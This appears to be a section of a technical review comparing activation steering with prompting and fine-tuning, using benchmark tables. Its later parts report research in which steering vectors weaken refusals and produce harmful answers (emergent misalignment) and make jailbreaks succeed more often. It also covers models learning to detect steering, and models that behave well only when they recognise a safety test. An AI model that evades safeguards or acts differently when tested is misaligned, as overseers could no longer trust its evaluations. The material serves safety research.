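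## What steering costs and how it compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments so far compare steering methods with one another. But prompting and fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, so steering is worth using only if it achieves something they can't or does less damage.

### AxBench: working a concept into an answer

Several comparisons build on *AxBench* (2025), the benchmark behind the FLAS scores above, in which a model has to bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Its Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B tests cover 500 concepts each, with 72 training examples per concept. If $C$, $I$ and $F$ are the judge's scores for concept, relevance and fluency, the overall score is

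$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. A fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets nothing, and neither does gibberish about the concept.

Heyman and Vandeputte list the original scores beside those of later methods:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
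| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer (later) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR (later) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

In the original comparison, prompting scored highest on both models, and steering with a difference of means scored less than a third as much. But the task suits prompting, because an instruction to mention a concept even when it seems out of context is easy to put into words. The scores also cover only adding a concept, not suppressing one, and prompts meant to suppress a concept sometimes have the opposite effect.

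These results are also weak evidence about fine-tuning. Seventy-two examples per concept are too few to expect fine-tuning to perform at its best. LoRA also scored lower on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the other methods scored higher, which suggests poorly chosen training settings rather than a limit of the technique.

### Later methods that match prompting

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the poor result for sparse autoencoders. They used labelled data to select and describe the features, and steering with those features scored close to LoRA. But LoRA itself scored below prompting.

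A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method that acts at every layer, makes more of a difference. It beats prompting on both models because its outputs express the concept more strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, this comes with noticeably less relevant answers.

Heyman and Vandeputte also steered models towards three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and compared the methods at equal coherence. The table gives the average trait score out of 100 when the steered answers are as coherent as the prompted ones:

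| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant shift, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained constant shifts, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

A-PSR beats prompting on all three models, but by a large margin only on Qwen. Constant shifts trained together at every layer do nearly as well, and on Llama-3.2-3B they do better. So most of the improvement over a difference of means seems to come from training and using all the layers, not from varying the strength from token to token.

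Steering did less well on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey formatting instructions that a script can check. Prompting beat A-PSR by 14 points on Gemma-2-9B, and the gap was smaller on the other three models. Some of the instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "use sections" can't specify that number. When these instructions were excluded, the best version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

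A user can also combine steering with prompting. Adding the single-layer version to the prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. It lowered coherence by 6 points on Mistral and hardly at all on Gemma.

### Side effects under one protocol

Yang and colleagues looked at a much wider range of side effects. They compared 19 activation steering methods with two kinds of prompt, LoRA and supervised fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and measured how strongly each expressed the AxBench concepts. They also tracked eleven measures of damage:

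- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and obeying formatting instructions
- truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

For each measure $j$, they divided the loss by the width $s_j$ of its scale, and then took the plain average:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j},$$

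with the sign reversed where a lower value is better. If $D$ is 0.1, the measures have got worse by a tenth of their range on average.

The next table shows some of the results for 50 concepts on English instructions. Each value is the change from the unsteered model's score, and the underlying scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Overall gain, 9B | Overall gain, 2B |
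|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| One fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means, shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

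A-PSR ranked first on both models by AxBench score, but its average damage $D$ was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one. Yang and colleagues ran six of the eleven measures on all 500 concepts and the five more resource-intensive ones on 50. No steering method beat the tailored prompt on both concept expression and damage. Methods that learn from training responses generally had a better trade-off than those that only compute a direction from activations.

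In this comparison, A-PSR does more damage than the prompt but also expresses the concept more strongly, and some users will accept that tradeoff. On the 9B model, the blunter fixed prompt expresses the concept about as strongly as A-PSR but loses more than twice as much relevance.

The result depends little on weighting the eleven measures equally. When Yang and colleagues recomputed the comparison with a million random weightings, the tailored prompt kept its position in more than 99.8% of them on both models. The share fell to 89% on Gemma-2-2B and 92% on Gemma-2-9B when the weightings put nearly all the weight on a few measures, so a user who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

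The design probably puts some methods at a disadvantage. All single-layer methods act at layer 20, which is near the middle of the 9B model but three quarters of the way through the 2B model. The single-layer version of A-PSR gained 0.93 overall on the 9B model and 0.32 on the 2B model, so layer 20 may be a poor choice for the 2B model. FLAS was trained on 500 concepts, while Jin and colleagues used 16,000. The comparison also leaves out Linear-AcT and LinEAS, so it doesn't show how well maps that match the target distribution would perform.

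### Other languages and smaller datasets

Yang and colleagues repeated the concept test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods still produced answers that expressed the concept, but the answers got worse. With a difference of means on Gemma-2-2B, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31, while the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring only concept expression would have missed this decline.

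In the new languages, the tailored prompt kept all of its overall gain on the 2B model, while A-PSR kept 92% and FLAS kept 43%. On the 9B model, A-PSR and the prompt each kept about 95%.

Prompting also needs no labelled examples. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR fell behind the tailored prompt on both models, by 0.91 to 1.06 on Gemma-2-9B and by 0.63 to 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. LoRA's gain on Gemma-2-9B fell to only 0.09.

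### How evaluations mislead

Steering can make a model's output non-toxic by reducing it to nonsense, as contrastive activation addition did with DeepSeek-7B. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, show how this distorts a safety test. They steered Qwen3.5-27B with vectors that weaken its refusals, gave it 313 harmful requests, and measured the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent. That share was 0.3% at strength 1, rose to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and to zero at 5.

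At strength 1, every answer was coherent and nearly all were harmless. The answers at strength 5 look equally safe, but only 4 of the 313 passed the coherence test. A researcher who tested only the highest strength and didn't check coherence might report that steering had made the model safe.

Tuning the strength on the test data causes a subtler error by inflating the measured success rate. Suppose a researcher tests 14 strengths on 100 yes-or-no questions each, and every strength has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 8.5 points too high on average.

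Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose steering strengths using the evaluation data. The resulting bias is probably small, because they tested 500 concepts with ten instructions each. The prompts had no strength to tune, so the bias favours steering and can't explain why prompting did well.

Multiple-choice results also need careful interpretation, because Im and Li's ranking of steering vectors changed when the model had to write its own answers. Yang and colleagues' tests of knowledge, truthfulness and social bias use only the probabilities of the candidate answers, so they don't show whether the model could write a correct explanation. Their mathematics and formatting tests do require generated text, up to 1,024 tokens. The judge that scores fluency sees at most 128 tokens, which may be too few to reveal a gradual decline.

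The judge models are imperfect as well. In a check on AxBench, five people each scored 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge is about as good as another person, though the agreement is only moderate. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random disagreement, but not a consistent bias towards one style of text.

### Broad harm from a narrow vector

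Some side effects are more serious than a lower test score. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector can cause the same effect without changing the weights.

Their source and target activations come from the same inputs and two different models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then removed the answers and ran the requests through both the original and the copy. If $a^i_{\ell,t}$ is the original model's activation at token $t$ of request $i$, and $b^i_{\ell,t}$ is the copy's, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

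$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{t=1}^{K_i}\big(b^i_{\ell,t} - a^i_{\ell,t}\big),$$

where $K_i$ is the number of tokens in the request. Because both models read the same text, topic and phrasing largely cancel.

They added $3v_\ell$ to the original model at two to four neighbouring layers, while it processed the prompt and generated the next three tokens. The test requests came from StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two collections of harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and violence. These are the percentages of answers that were both harmful and coherent:

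| Model | StrongREJECT: original, fine-tuned, steered | HEx-PHI: original, fine-tuned, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0, 11.5, 18.2 | 0.3, 21.7, 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3, 13.4, 19.8 | 0.0, 26.3, 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0, 19.8, 23.3 | 0.0, 28.7, 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6, 21.7, 57.5 | 4.3, 32.7, 62.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9, 1.9, 11.2 | 2.7, 6.7, 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2, 0.6, 20.5 | 4.3, 8.0, 34.0 |

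Steering made every model answer harmful requests far more often. On Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from copies of the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made it answer them more often.

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from, but this depends on the steering strength. They used three times the average change that fine-tuning had caused, and adding it at neighbouring layers of the residual stream probably makes the total larger. At strength 1, the same kind of vector had almost no effect when added at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. The difference between steering and fine-tuning on that model is also uncertain, because a separate test with apparently the same settings gave 33.6% on StrongREJECT instead of 23.3%. Rates were also lower after fine-tuning partly because the fine-tuned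 models sometimes answered with irrelevant code, which can fail the coherence test.

As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector in the same way from a copy of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on secure code. Steering with it produced no harmful answers on either test, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. So steering doesn't by itself cause harmful answers. But they didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, and the secure-code vector may have been shorter. A longer one might also have produced harmful answers, since Korznikov and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that even random vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests.

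The result may also not be emergent misalignment. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI contain direct requests, so a high score may mean only that steering weakened refusal. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) provide better evidence for the broader effect. They found that steering vectors for writing vulnerable code also led the model to give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts.

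Steering vectors with a harmless purpose can still weaken a model's safeguards. Cao and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2026), who found that steering a model to produce structured output such as JSON made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeed more often.

### Can a model tell that it is being steered?

Some safety tests use steering on the assumption that the model won't detect it. *Steering Awareness* tested this on seven models by adding a concept vector at the last token of a prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. Before they were trained to detect steering, the models reported the intervention in 0% to 8% of trials.

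The researchers then used LoRA to train the models to report an added vector and name its concept. The training data also included prompts with no vector, random vectors and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, detection rates ranged from 43% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, which named the right concept 71% of the time. No model gave a false positive in the main test, but Gemma 2 9B did in 4% to 6% of trials in another test.

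The models usually failed to detect weak steering. On Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from zero at half the natural length of the difference of means to 56% at the full length and 94% at twice that length. Detection also depended on the vector's direction. With all vectors scaled to the same length, the normal of a logistic classifier (cosine similarity of 0.86 to the difference of means) was detected in 91% of trials, and a principal component (cosine similarity of 0.29) in 1%. The models had been trained on differences of means and had evidently learned to recognise a family of directions rather than tampering in general.

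Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. Part of this gap comes from the evaluation problem described above. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't count as the intended wrong answer.

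The training itself also lowered Gemma 2 9B's MMLU accuracy from 73.9% to 51.1% and its score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of complying with harmful requests from 1% to 23% before any steering.

### Steering inside a safety test

A model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025) therefore steered models that recognise tests to act as they would in ordinary use.

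If a model behaves worse under such a vector, the vector may have stopped it from detecting that it is being tested, or may have weakened its refusals directly, as the insecure-code vectors did. Running the same test with other vectors of equal length, and checking that the answers stay coherent, would help distinguish these explanations.

A model might also detect the steering vector and change its behaviour in response. *Steering Awareness* shows that models can learn to report an intervention, but it does not show that they would use this information strategically. The risk looks modest for current systems, since Lindsey (2025) found that production Claude models detected injected vectors unreliably. But a model's failure to report a vector is poor evidence that it did not detect one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found detection signals inside open models that the final layers suppressed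 before they reached the answer.
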